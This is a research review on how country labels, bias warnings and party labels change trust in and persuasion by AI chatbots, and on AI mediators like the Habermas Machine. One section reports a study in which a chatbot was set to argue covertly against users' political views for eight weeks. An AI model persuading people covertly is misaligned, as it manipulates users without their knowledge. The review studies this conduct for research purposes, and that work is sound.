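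The label did affect trust before the debate began. Participants rated the Chinese model lower on what Liu and colleagues call human-like trust, the belief that a model is honest and cares about its users (d = 0.26). They rated the two models practically the same on competence, and after the debate they rated them as similarly objective. The researchers did not measure human-like trust again, so the three rounds of debate may or may not have closed the gap. They also did not include a model with no nationality, so the Chinese label may have lowered trust or the American label may have raised it.

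Liu and colleagues used an equivalence test to check how large an effect they could have missed. It ruled out any difference in persuasion larger than d = 0.28. The average shift was 10.4 points, or d = 0.59, so 0.28 is about 5 points, nearly half of the shift. The study is therefore good evidence that Americans don't simply stop listening to a Chinese chatbot, but it could have failed to detect a label that reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by a fifth.

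Some of the 10.4 points may not have been persuasion. The study had no comparison group that skipped the debate, and the researchers scored everyone as starting on the side opposite the chatbot's. People rarely give exactly the same answer to a question twice, and those who start near one end of a scale tend to drift towards the middle, which here would count as moving towards the chatbot's side. If some of the change was drift, the Chinese label had less persuasion to reduce.

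The researchers also excluded 40 people who could not remember the model's name or country. Aronow and colleagues advise against this kind of exclusion, but it probably did little harm here. The people who forgot the label were probably the ones it affected least, so leaving them out should have made its effect look larger.

Liu and colleagues expected the Chinese label to matter most to people high in collective narcissism, the belief that one's own nation is exceptional and gets too little recognition. These people changed their minds less than others did, but this was equally true for both models.

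### A verdict with no argument

Liu's participants could weigh the chatbot's arguments. Many labels on social media give a verdict without reasons, and country of origin may matter more there. Chua and Han (2026), in *How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?*, showed 139 people in Singapore a false health story with a red warning beneath it that gave no reasons. For some the warning read "marked fake by the U.S.-based AI model", and for others "marked fake by the China-based AI model".

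In this experiment, the country made a difference of about 0.32 points on a five-point scale. How credible people found the fact-checker statistically explained about half of that difference. Chua and Han do not state in their results which country's warning worked better, although they had reasoned that people associate American AI with openness and Chinese AI with censorship.

This fits the idea that a name matters most when readers have to take a claim on trust, but it is weak evidence. The sample was small, and Chua and Han recruited some of it by word of mouth. Both warnings also had suspiciously large effects. The story's average credibility fell from 4.32 to 1.54 out of 5, probably in part because participants had rated the same story minutes earlier and could guess what the warning was for. Both models were also foreign to Singaporeans, and Americans comparing their own country's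 AI with a rival's might react differently.

### Labels that readers do not notice

A country label can also fail because hardly anyone notices it. In 2022, Twitter (now X) put a line of small grey text under the names of state-run media accounts. Betzer, Booth and colleagues copied this format in a preregistered experiment with 2,555 Americans, reported in *State Media Tagging Does Not Affect Perceived Tweet Accuracy*. Participants judged 16 tweets, six of them from *Global Times*, a Chinese state outlet. About 12.6% claimed to have heard of *Global Times*, almost the same share as for an outlet the researchers had made up.

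Three groups each saw a different tag on the *Global Times* tweets, linking the outlet to China, Serbia or an unnamed state. A fourth group instead saw the words "False information" under the false tweets, and a fifth saw no tags. The table shows how accurate each group thought the false *Global Times* claims were.

| What participants saw | Average perceived accuracy of false claims (1–4) |
|---|---|
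| No tag | 1.92 |
| "China state-affiliated media" | 1.99 |
| "Serbia state-affiliated media" | 1.98 |
| "State-affiliated media" | 1.92 |
| "False information" | 1.73 |

The researchers chose China because about 89% of Americans viewed it negatively, and Serbia because the most common opinion of it, held by about 46%, was neutral. None of the three tags measurably reduced belief, but the fact-check label did. In the three tag groups, only 14.6–31.3% of people correctly reported what kind of label they had seen, compared with 52.1% in the fact-check group. Most participants had read the tweets, since more than 80% passed a check on their content.

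Allowing for chance, the China tag could have lowered average belief by at most about 0.04 points. But if only a quarter of participants noticed it and the rest were unaffected, a fall of 0.14 points among those who noticed, close to the fact-check label's average effect, would produce about the same average. So Twitter's tag did not work, but knowing that a claim comes from Chinese state media might still matter. Betzer and colleagues note that earlier experiments found an effect with more prominent labels, such as a red alert symbol or text placed over a video, though those tests used Russian media.

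Liu's participants, by contrast, read a whole paragraph about the model and its country, and the analysis included only those who remembered both. The result is therefore much better evidence that people noticed the country and were persuaded anyway. A chatbot's name at the top of its window is also hard to miss, but a developer's name in small type under a news article might have no more effect than Twitter's grey tag.

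### Invented names and real ones

Liu and colleagues invented the model names, so they could change a model's nationality without changing its track record. Nobody could have already used or heard about ZhengheAI, so the result reflects only its nationality and whatever Americans assume about Chinese technology.

Many Americans have heard of DeepSeek. Some may know it for censored answers or worry about where their data goes, and others may have used its model and liked it. Naming DeepSeek could therefore lower acceptance either more or less than the words "a Chinese company" do, and an experiment with ZhengheAI can't show which.

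Real models also write different answers. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy compared how DeepSeek, ChatGPT and the French model Mistral described the war in Ukraine. All three criticized Russia, but DeepSeek's answers also portrayed the United States as exploiting Ukraine to weaken Russia. An American who discounts DeepSeek on this subject may be making a reasonable guess about the text. That guess would have been wrong in Liu's experiment, because an American model wrote the supposedly Chinese arguments.

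Neither of Liu's topics directly involved China's interests. By Bayes' rule, a reader should discount a source only where they think it would make the same claim whether or not it was true. Someone might believe that a Chinese model would defend Beijing's position on Taiwan regardless of the facts, and still see no reason for it to mislead them about social media. If readers reason this way, the label should have roughly the effect Liu found for social media and a much larger effect for Taiwan.

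Surveillance was somewhat closer than social media to the subjects on which Americans might distrust a Chinese model. The evidence that the label made no difference was weaker for surveillance, with a Bayes factor of 3.5 in favour of no difference, compared with 14 for social media. This is only a hint that the topic matters, since each topic had only about half the participants.

Invented names are even less useful for studying party politics, because people don't associate a new name with any party, and those associations are what a test of Grok or Claude has to measure. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that telling people ChatGPT is biased makes it less persuasive, but this shows the effect of a claim of bias rather than the effect of a name.

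### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

Chinese users have had more experience choosing between the two countries' models. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both a Chinese AI product and a foreign one. The survey, conducted between February and April 2025, measured two kinds of trust in DeepSeek and ChatGPT: confidence in the model's ability, and an emotional bond with it.

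The more people trusted their country's institutions, the more emotional trust they had in DeepSeek and the higher they rated its abilities relative to ChatGPT's. DeepSeek's advantage was smaller among people who trusted institutions less. The effect of a model's nationality therefore depends partly on how people view their own country's institutions. Israeli hawks in the study by Maoz and colleagues marked down a peace proposal from their own government, and Chinese users who distrust their institutions may likewise give a Chinese model little credit for being Chinese.

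Huang and colleagues ran a survey and did not change any labels, so they can't separate the effect of the name from the quality of the two products. Their participants are also unusual. Many were young students, and because people in China generally need a VPN or similar workaround to reach ChatGPT, its users there have already gone to some trouble to use a foreign model.

One person can trust Chinese and American models for different reasons. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports on interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai, 17 of whom strongly preferred Chinese tools. One graduate student used DeepSeek because she wanted her data to stay in China, but took complaints about her university to ChatGPT so that the Chinese government would not find out. A lawyer said that Chinese models gave "template-like" answers about the government's shortcomings, while ChatGPT offered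 several specific criticisms.

For these users, the same label made a model seem safer to use but its answers on politics less believable. Neither a single trust score nor an experiment that measures only persuasion would show both effects. Liu's participants argued about surveillance and social media with a chatbot they would never use again, and none had to decide whether to tell it something private.

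## Telling people that the model is against their party

Readers who see only a developer's name have to decide for themselves whether the model favours one side, whereas a claim of bias, such as Donald Trump's that AI is "woke", gives them the conclusion. DiGiuseppe and Robison, two political scientists at Leiden University, tested how much such a claim weakens an otherwise persuasive chatbot.

### Four screens before a conversation

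In December 2025 and January 2026, researchers asked Americans about six beliefs that most academic economists reject, chosen so that they would not all suit the same party. These included the beliefs that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that an immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for a citizen. On each topic, people chose between the misconception and a statement of the economists' view, then rated their agreement with their choice from 0 to 4. Of 2,414 people, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more misconceptions, and the analysis included 2,144.

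Each participant discussed one of their misconceptions with ChatGPT for three rounds. The researchers had instructed the model (GPT-4.1) to argue for the economists' consensus as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence. Just before the conversation, a computer picked one of four screens at random:

- A blank waiting screen.
- A general note that no AI system is perfectly neutral, that developers try to reduce bias, and that people should treat the answers as helpful tools and not as the final truth.
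- A lighter warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the other party. Republicans read about left-leaning material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites. Democrats read about right-leaning material from cable news, X and conservative websites.
- A stronger warning that made a similar claim and added facts about Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Republicans read that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Trump's inaugural fund and his criticism of their party, and saw him at the White House with Trump.

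The facts about Altman were true and the photographs were real. After the conversation, people answered the questions about their misconception again. Anyone who now chose the economists' statement scored 0.

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost | Persuasion lost, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 | – | – |
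| General note on bias | about 1.17 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Lighter warning | 0.93 | 23% | 0.18 |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 | 28% | 0.22 |

The percentages are the movement lost to each warning divided by the movement without a warning. The lighter warning reduced movement by (1.20 − 0.93) ÷ 1.20, or about 23% (95% CI 9% to 35%), and the stronger one by (1.20 − 0.86) ÷ 1.20, or about 28% (95% CI 16% to 40%). Both warnings clearly made ChatGPT less persuasive, but most of its effect remained even with the stronger one.

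Full reversals fell more steeply. Among people who had strongly agreed with a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw the blank screen ended up with no agreement at all or on the economists' side. After the stronger warning, 22.1% did, a drop of more than a third. A reversal moves someone at least 3 points down the scale. If the 12 in every 100 people who no longer reversed did not move at all, this group's average movement would fall by about 0.37 points, roughly the warning's whole effect (0.34). The warning may have worked mostly by stopping some people from switching sides, with little effect on the rest.

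The stronger warning could have removed more than 28% of ChatGPT's effect. As in Liu's experiment with the supposedly Chinese chatbot, every group had the conversation, so part of the movement may be drift that would have happened without it. If drift accounted for 0.2 of the 1.20 points, ChatGPT's real effect was 1.0 point and the stronger warning removed 34% of it.

The warnings affected both parties. Among people who saw the blank screen, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them, but after either warning the two parties no longer differed significantly. The warnings reduced persuasion somewhat more among Democrats, though chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.40). The reduction was no larger among strong partisans or people who disliked the other party most, which is surprising if party loyalty drives the effect.

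### What Altman's politics added

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by only 0.07 points more than the lighter one, or about 0.05 standard deviations. Based on the paper's standard errors, the true difference could be anywhere from 0.06 standard deviations in favor of the lighter warning to 0.16 in favor of the stronger one. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take about 6,800 people in each group, and this study had about 536.

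Even that small difference may not be due to the mention of Altman, because the warnings also differed in wording. The lighter one said that skewed training data "may cause" slanted answers, and the stronger one said that it "causes" them.

Altman's politics may still matter when people hear about them alone. The QuitGPT boycott, for example, is about an executive's donation and not about training data. Participants here learned of his donations along with a claim that the model itself was slanted, and that claim may have left little suspicion for the donations to add. To measure the effect of a developer's politics, researchers would need a group that reads about the donations with no mention of the model's answers, which this study did not have.

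The study did show that a selective but truthful account can make the same executive look like an opponent to either party.

### Arguing back

People could have resisted ChatGPT by losing interest, typing a few words and waiting for the conversation to end. To check for this, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words people wrote and had another model, GPT-5 mini, compare pairs of conversations. In separate runs, it chose the conversation in which the human was more argumentative and the one in which the human was more dismissive. It compared each of 2,010 conversations about 60 times on each trait.

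The researchers turned these choices into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If two conversations have scores a and b,

P(the first is judged more argumentative) = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Two equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. The model finds the scores that best fit all the choices.

People who had read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more. The researchers found little sign that they were more dismissive, but consider that measure less reliable because few people in any group were dismissive. Their responses resemble the long lists of objections that students in Taber and Lodge's research wrote to arguments they disliked, and DiGiuseppe and Robison see them as a sign of motivated reasoning.

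But pushing back is also sensible for someone who has just learned that the other speaker may be slanted. The cases where ChatGPT argued against the side it supposedly favoured are more informative. For example, a Republican who believes in rent control might read that ChatGPT leans left and then hear it explain why rent control harms housing. A left-leaning model would be expected to defend rent control, so its criticism should count for more. Yet the researchers found that the warnings weakened persuasion whether or not the misconception fitted the person's party. People seem to have discounted everything the model said, regardless of which way its bias would push. This evidence is tentative because splitting the sample leaves few people in each group.

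The stronger warning also lowered other kinds of acceptance. People rated ChatGPT's arguments as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and were less willing to use it again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). Their trust in AI chatbots in general fell less (d = −0.10). They also became less supportive of politicians using AI to learn about policy (d = −0.24), although they had read nothing about that.

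### The claim that the model is on your side

No group in this experiment read that ChatGPT leaned towards their own party, but outside the laboratory both parties hear the same claim. When Trump calls a chatbot woke, Democrats hear that it may be on their side, as well as Republicans hearing that it is against them.

The size of the polarised response therefore depends on how Democrats react to the claim, which the study did not measure. Suppose the claim cuts Republicans' movement by 0.34 points. If Democrats see the chatbot as an ally, trust it more and move 0.34 points further, the parties' responses differ by 0.68 points and the average is unchanged. If Democrats ignore the claim, the difference is 0.34 points. If Democrats distrust any slant and also move 0.34 points less, there is no polarised response, and the claim makes the chatbot less persuasive to everyone.

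A warning can make a chatbot less persuasive without mentioning a party, which is some reason to take that last possibility seriously. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, warned some participants that language models can have motives other than accuracy, and that someone can instruct them to persuade or to present only one side. Across two experiments, 3,208 Americans then talked with a model instructed to change their view on housing or on one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%).

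In the second experiment, also telling some people which way the model would argue made no significant difference. As with Altman's donations, the extra detail added little once people expected a slant. Trust in AI in general fell by 0.8 points out of 100, which could be due to chance.

The general note in the ChatGPT experiment had no such effect, although it also mentioned bias. It said that developers design their models to give balanced answers, whereas Orchinik and Rand warned people of deliberate persuasion. The effect seems to depend on whether people come to suspect that the model will argue for one side.

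### Chatbots that speak for a party

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots presented as representing either the participant's own party or the other one. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their opinion of it and then talked with one of the chatbots. Half the chatbots for each party agreed with the participant and half disagreed. All of them used GPT-4.1 and stayed polite.

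The table compares each combination with an in-party chatbot that agreed, the kind of political conversation people have most often. Satisfaction and willingness are on five-point scales.

| Chatbot | Satisfaction with the conversation | Willingness to discuss politics with that party again | Trust in AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-party, disagrees | −0.80 | −0.23 | −0.50 |
| Out-party, agrees | −0.28 | −0.63 | −0.45 |
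| Out-party, disagrees | −0.71 | −0.82 | −0.26 |

Trust in AI fell most when a chatbot from the person's own party disagreed with them. It fell nearly as much when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, and about half as much when that chatbot disagreed. People therefore lost the most trust when the chatbot's opinion did not match its party label.

That could be a reasonable reaction. Participants in those two groups also thought the chatbot represented its party less accurately, and an AI that plays a Democrat badly may well do other things badly. Kim and colleagues also did not preregister the trust result, and no group talked to a chatbot without a party, so some of the "loss" may be a gain in the comparison group, whose chatbot flattered them. Participants also did not always notice both the label and the opinion. Only 54% of those whose in-party chatbot disagreed with them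 noticed that it mostly disagreed.

The conversations made people like the other party a little more, or their own a little less, but did not measurably change their positions on the issue. The experiment therefore can't show whether a party label weakens persuasion. Nearly all the effects on people's views of the parties had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later.

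### Fact-checkers with a visible slant

In the fact-checking experiments by He and colleagues, most people correctly judged each bot's slant from its sources. In the first study, 412 people rated eight headlines, checked four with each bot, and rated them again on a five-point trust scale. In the second, 293 people chose one bot and kept it for all eight headlines.

When a bot correctly called a headline true, trust in the headline rose by 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second. When a bot correctly called a headline false, trust fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points. The bot's politics made little difference. For true headlines in the first study, the gap between like-minded and opposing bots had a Cliff's delta of 0.11. Cliff's delta is the chance that a randomly chosen change from one group is larger than one from the other, minus the chance that it is smaller. A value of 0 means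 no difference, and 1 means every change in one group is larger than every change in the other.

Politics mattered much more when people chose the bot. In the second study, 89% of liberals and 75% of moderates chose the left-leaning bot, while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People who chose the right-leaning bot got less accurate verdicts on true headlines. It labelled 80–86% of them correctly, compared with 88–91% for the left-leaning bot. A wrong verdict lowered trust in a true headline by about as much as a correct one raised it.

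A chatbot's arguments can also persuade one party less than the other without any label or warning. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, had American voters discuss policy with language models and found that people moved less when a model argued against their own party. The models persuaded people only when the researchers had instructed the models to take a side. So if a well-known chatbot persuades one party less than the other, its reputation need not be the reason. DiGiuseppe and Robison could rule out this explanation for their result because they assigned the warnings at random and gave the model the same instructions every time.

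### Why a country label did less

Liu and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasion between a supposedly Chinese chatbot and a supposedly American one, probably because participants learned who had made the model but nothing about its answers. To discount its arguments, they had to conclude that a Chinese company would want to mislead them about surveillance or social media. People in the ChatGPT experiment did not have to infer a bias, because they read that the model's answers on economic issues might favour the other party just before it argued with them about economics.

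Liu's introduction praised the Chinese model as state-of-the-art, which may have offset some distrust, whereas neither ChatGPT warning praised the product.

| Study | What participants learned about the chatbot | Effect on persuasion or trust in headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A Chinese or an American company made it | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | It uses left-leaning or right-leaning sources | Small difference, and only for true headlines |
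| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Its training data favours the other party | 23% less |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The same, and its developer's chief executive has helped the other party | 28% less |
| Orchinik and Rand | It may have a motive to persuade and may select its evidence | 48% less |

The larger effects come from claims about how the model will argue, and the smaller ones from facts about the origin of the model or its sources. The order of the rows is only suggestive, because the topics, models and samples all differ.

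A claim of bias also seems to reduce an argument's effect more than a party leader's disagreement does. The partisans studied by Tappin and his colleagues considered their leader's position along with the argument, whereas an accusation of bias gives people a reason to discount the argument itself. Open hostility may reduce the effect further. DiGiuseppe and Robison cite a 2025 experiment by Jin Woo Kim on the Affordable Care Act, in which policy information moved people by 6 percentage points in a calm setting, but by only 3 when the researcher had first reinforced their party identity and then presented the information rudely.

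### The smallest effect each study could detect

Part of the contrast may come from the size of the samples. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is, in standard deviations,

smallest detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 ÷ n)

An effect must be 1.96 standard errors from zero to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the threshold 50% of the time, and adding 0.84, for a total of 2.80, raises the chance to 80%. Liu and colleagues had about 200 people under each label, so the smallest effect they had an 80% chance of detecting was 2.80 × 0.10 = 0.28. DiGiuseppe and Robison had about 536 people in each group, which lowers that minimum to 2.80 × 0.061 = 0.17. Their stronger warning had an effect of 0.22, which was large enough for their own study to detect reliably,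 but a study with 200 people per group would detect it only about 60% of the time.

Researchers can detect smaller effects by adjusting for people's views before the conversation, which removes some of the noise. The smallest detectable effect is then multiplied by √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variation in final answers that the earlier answers and other controls explain. When DiGiuseppe and Robison planned their study, they assumed an R² of 0.50, which would have lowered the smallest detectable effect from 0.17 to 0.12. The actual R² was only 0.16, which lowered the smallest detectable effect to about 0.16, so the study was less sensitive than planned but still sensitive enough.

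Liu's study looks weaker in this comparison if a label removes a fixed share of persuasion. The study's chatbot moved people by 0.59 standard deviations, so a 28% reduction would be 0.165. A study with 200 people per label would detect an effect of that size a little under 40% of the time. Raising the chance to 80% would take about 575 people per label.

Liu's result shows only that a country label probably doesn't have a much larger effect than a party warning, not that its effect is smaller. On topics unrelated to the country, a country label alone probably does have less effect than a claim of bias, since Liu's Bayes factors favoured no difference. But the gap may be smaller than "28%" and "no effect" suggest. A study that randomised both within one sample of a few thousand people could measure it.

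### One conversation and eight weeks

All these experiments measured the effect of one short session, and the ChatGPT participants read their warning just before the conversation. In daily life, someone may hear that a chatbot is biased and ask it about rent a few days later, after getting many useful answers about other things. The claim's effect could fade, as distrust of a source did in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, or the person's own experience could confirm or replace the claim.

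The longest relevant study is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built their own chatbot platform, let registered voters get used to it for four weeks, and then randomised 3,160 of them. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

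Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. The hidden version had few chances to work, because the chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations and 40% of the people in that group never saw it mentioned. Timing probably explains some of the gap too, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. In a separate test on the same platform, a conversation that favoured social media shifted opinion by 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

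No one in this experiment was told that the model was biased, but the results suggest where such a warning would matter. A warning that removed 28% of the open conversation's effect would reduce it by about 0.10 standard deviations. Removing the same share of the hidden effect would reduce it by about 0.01, too little for almost any study to detect. A warning can therefore noticeably weaken persuasion only where people argue with a chatbot about politics, which they seldom do outside survey experiments.

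Users also noticed the slant without being told. People whose chatbot argued covertly were more likely than users of the unmodified one to say that it felt biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was trying to persuade them (0.13). They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each), though they trusted it about as much. The warning in the ChatGPT experiment also made people less willing to use the chatbot again. He's participants mostly chose a fact-checker that shared their politics.

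It is less clear whether a perceived slant drives people away. Over the eight weeks, people with the slanted chatbot sent about as many messages as everyone else. But Velez and colleagues paid all participants to have at least ten conversations a week, so even users who had lost patience with the chatbot had a reason to keep using it.

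## What AI mediators do and how people receive them

An AI mediator collects the views of a group's members and drafts statements they might jointly endorse. It is not supposed to take a position, unlike the chatbots in the persuasion experiments, which argued for one. People still need to trust it, because it puts their opinions into words and decides which compromises the group will see. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine. Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who held that people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

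### How the Habermas Machine writes a statement

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced the machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Group members, usually five people, never talk to one another but write to the machine privately, much as the parties to a dispute sometimes meet a human mediator separately.

Suppose the question is "Should we lower the voting age to 16?", one of the study's examples. Each person has five minutes to write 10 to 200 words. In this invented group, Asha and Tom want the lower age, Priya leans towards it, and Colin and Jean oppose it.

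A language model reads the question and the five opinions and writes a batch of candidate statements, 16 of them according to an explainer titled *Habermas Machine*. Three of the candidates might be:

- A: Lower the voting age to 16 in all elections.
- B: Keep it at 18 and teach more politics in schools.
- C: Try votes at 16 in local elections, teach more politics in schools, and review the results.

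Another, much smaller model then predicts how each person would rank the candidates. Given one person's opinion and one candidate, it scores how much that person would prefer the candidate. Sorting each person's scores gives their predicted ranking.

| Person | Predicted first choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | A | C | B |
| Tom | A | C | B |
| Priya | C | A | B |
| Colin | B | C | A |
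| Jean | B | C | A |

The machine uses these rankings to simulate an election in which every candidate faces every other. C beats A by 3 to 2, with votes from Priya, Colin and Jean, and beats B by 3 to 2, with votes from Asha, Tom and Priya. C therefore wins, although only Priya ranks it first and it would have come last if the machine had counted only first choices.

The counting rule is the Schulze method, which picks the statement that beats every other one to one, if there is one. If there isn't, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method compares chains of wins and treats each chain as only as strong as its narrowest win. It also stops near-identical statements from splitting the vote. With first-choice counting, two versions of A with one vote each would lose to B with two. The builders' later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and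 colleagues, 2026), adds that methods that add up scores may reward people who exaggerate how strongly they feel.

The machine repeats the process until it has four statements, which the five people then rank themselves. Each person writes a private critique of the winner. Colin might object that the statement doesn't explain what would count as a failed trial. The language model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to write new candidates, and the machine runs another simulated election. The group ranks the revised statements and finally chooses between the best revised one and the best original. The round takes about 15 minutes.

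The simulated election most distinguishes this system from an ordinary chatbot asked to summarise five opinions. When the researchers removed parts of the system, the election turned out to contribute most to people's endorsement of the statements. The small model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a far larger general-purpose model, because the researchers had trained it on real rankings.

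The mediator can also write things that nobody in the group suggested. The explainer reproduces a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without coercion, which none of the five participants had mentioned. The mediator is therefore partly an author, and people may reasonably care who built it.

### The 2024 experiments

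Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom across all their experiments. To compare the machine with people, they formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. The mediators had instructions on writing good statements and could earn a generous bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members compared one statement from the machine with one from their mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

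The human mediators were ordinary participants who could not revise their statements after critiques, so the comparison doesn't show that the machine is better than a professional. The machine's statements were also longer (126 words on average against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the machine's statements clearer and more informative. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

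People's views moved too. The researchers measured group agreement as the percentage of people on the larger side of an issue minus the percentage on the smaller, so a 4–1 split scores 60 and a 3–2 split scores 20. Across three sets of groups totaling 1,692 people, agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five adds 40 points, so an 8-point rise is equivalent to this happening in one of every five discussions. In the first set, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

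Reading other people's opinions didn't produce this effect. When another 372 people rated one another's opinions without a mediator, their agreement didn't change. But in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, views converged to a similar extent. This exploratory finding suggests that any good joint statement can bring people together, whether a person or an AI writes it.

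Majorities grew in 29–32% of rounds and minorities in 20–26%, so people moved towards the majority somewhat more often. The statements still gave the minority weight at least in proportion to its size. Tessler and colleagues measured this by using a language model to place each text on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of group members on average and had a weight of 29% in the first statements, which rose to 36% after the critiques.

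In April and May 2023 the researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of 200 people from the British population. Small groups separately discussed the same nine questions, and on some questions their views moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change.

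If many separate groups shift in the same direction, the AI mediator may have influenced them. The researchers tested whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" also shifted further that way. They found no significant relationship and concluded that bias in the model didn't cause the shifts. However, the estimate was positive (0.11, margin of error about ±0.14), so the test can't rule out a modest influence.

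### What participants knew about the mediator

Participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements. The article doesn't mention them learning that Google DeepMind had built it, and it doesn't say whether the machine's and the human's statements were labeled when people compared them. The full instructions are in a supplement.

The 56% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of a label, because the two statements were worded differently. If neither statement was labeled, it reflects a preference for the machine's text, and if both were, it also reflects what people thought of algorithms. Either way, we can't tell from it how the same groups would have reacted to a statement labeled "by Google's AI" or "by xAI's".

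Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a related problem in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to a summary by the research group MINT Lab, *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025), they were concerned that people had judged the machine's statements favourably because they thought it was objective. That trust, an example of the machine heuristic, could rest on a misunderstanding, since someone had to choose the ranking method and decide how to train the models. Researchers could test this as Festor and colleagues did for relationship advice, by presenting each statement, whether by the machine or a human mediator, as the work of an algorithm or of a person. They could then measure how much of the preference for the machine's statements depends on the label.

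### Sorting people's own sentences

On Polis, an online platform that policy-makers have used to consult the public, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. As Revel and Pénigaud (2025) explain in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, the software uses the votes to identify people who tend to vote alike. It then looks for statements that have support from people with little else in common, an approach known as bridging. Community Notes uses bridging to choose which corrections to show on X.

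For example, suppose 700 participants belong to one camp and 300 to another. One statement has the support of 90% of the larger camp but only 20% of the smaller, 690 people in all. Another has the support of 60% of each camp, or 600 people. Counting supporters favours the first statement, while bridging favours the second.

A person who distrusts the company behind Polis might suspect its sorting, but participants write the sentences and cast the votes. In the Habermas Machine, one model writes the sentences and another predicts the votes that decide which of them people see. If a developer's reputation affects how people see its products, a bad reputation should do more damage to a mediator that writes than to one that sorts. Nobody seems to have tested this.

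AI mediators that write have advantages over those that sort opinions. Polis can show where people agree, but it does little with their reasons, and someone still has to interpret its map of opinion. Revel and Pénigaud quote the platform's founder, who finds the conversations laborious to moderate and the results dense.

### Letting an AI take part for you

Polis and the Habermas Machine both need people to take part themselves. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built a public platform, described in *HABERMOLT*, that removes this requirement by giving each user an AI representative. The representative interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions on a schedule, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks the candidate statements, some of which other representatives have written. The platform uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. Users can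 edit anything their representative has written, and they get a weekly email prompting them to check one of its recent actions.

By the time of the paper, the platform had 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, on a scale where 1 means practically identical. The average was 0.745 when representatives wrote opinions from their notes alone and 0.649 when they first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview started with the same four words.

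The representatives may have been filling gaps in their notes with the language model's own views. The evidence is limited, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people who gave those interviews may have had more unusual views to begin with. But if the representatives were drawing mainly on their notes, longer notes should have made their opinions more distinctive, and they did not. Opinions from representatives that users ran on other software, probably with a wider range of models, were just as alike (0.747).

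If this is right, a user who rejects the result may distrust the system that combined the opinions, the model that wrote one for them, or both.

### The AI penalty

The British participants had signed up for a study, but a real consultation has to attract volunteers, and some people may stay away if they hear that AI will run it. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) use the term "AI penalty" for this reluctance and for the lower quality people expect when AI does the work instead of humans.

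In February 2025 they surveyed 1,850 adults, representative of the German population. Each respondent read about six tasks involved in running an online public discussion, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or choosing participants. The six were drawn at random from 12, and the descriptions credited three, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part. They also rated the process on fairness, trust and whether people like them would be heard.

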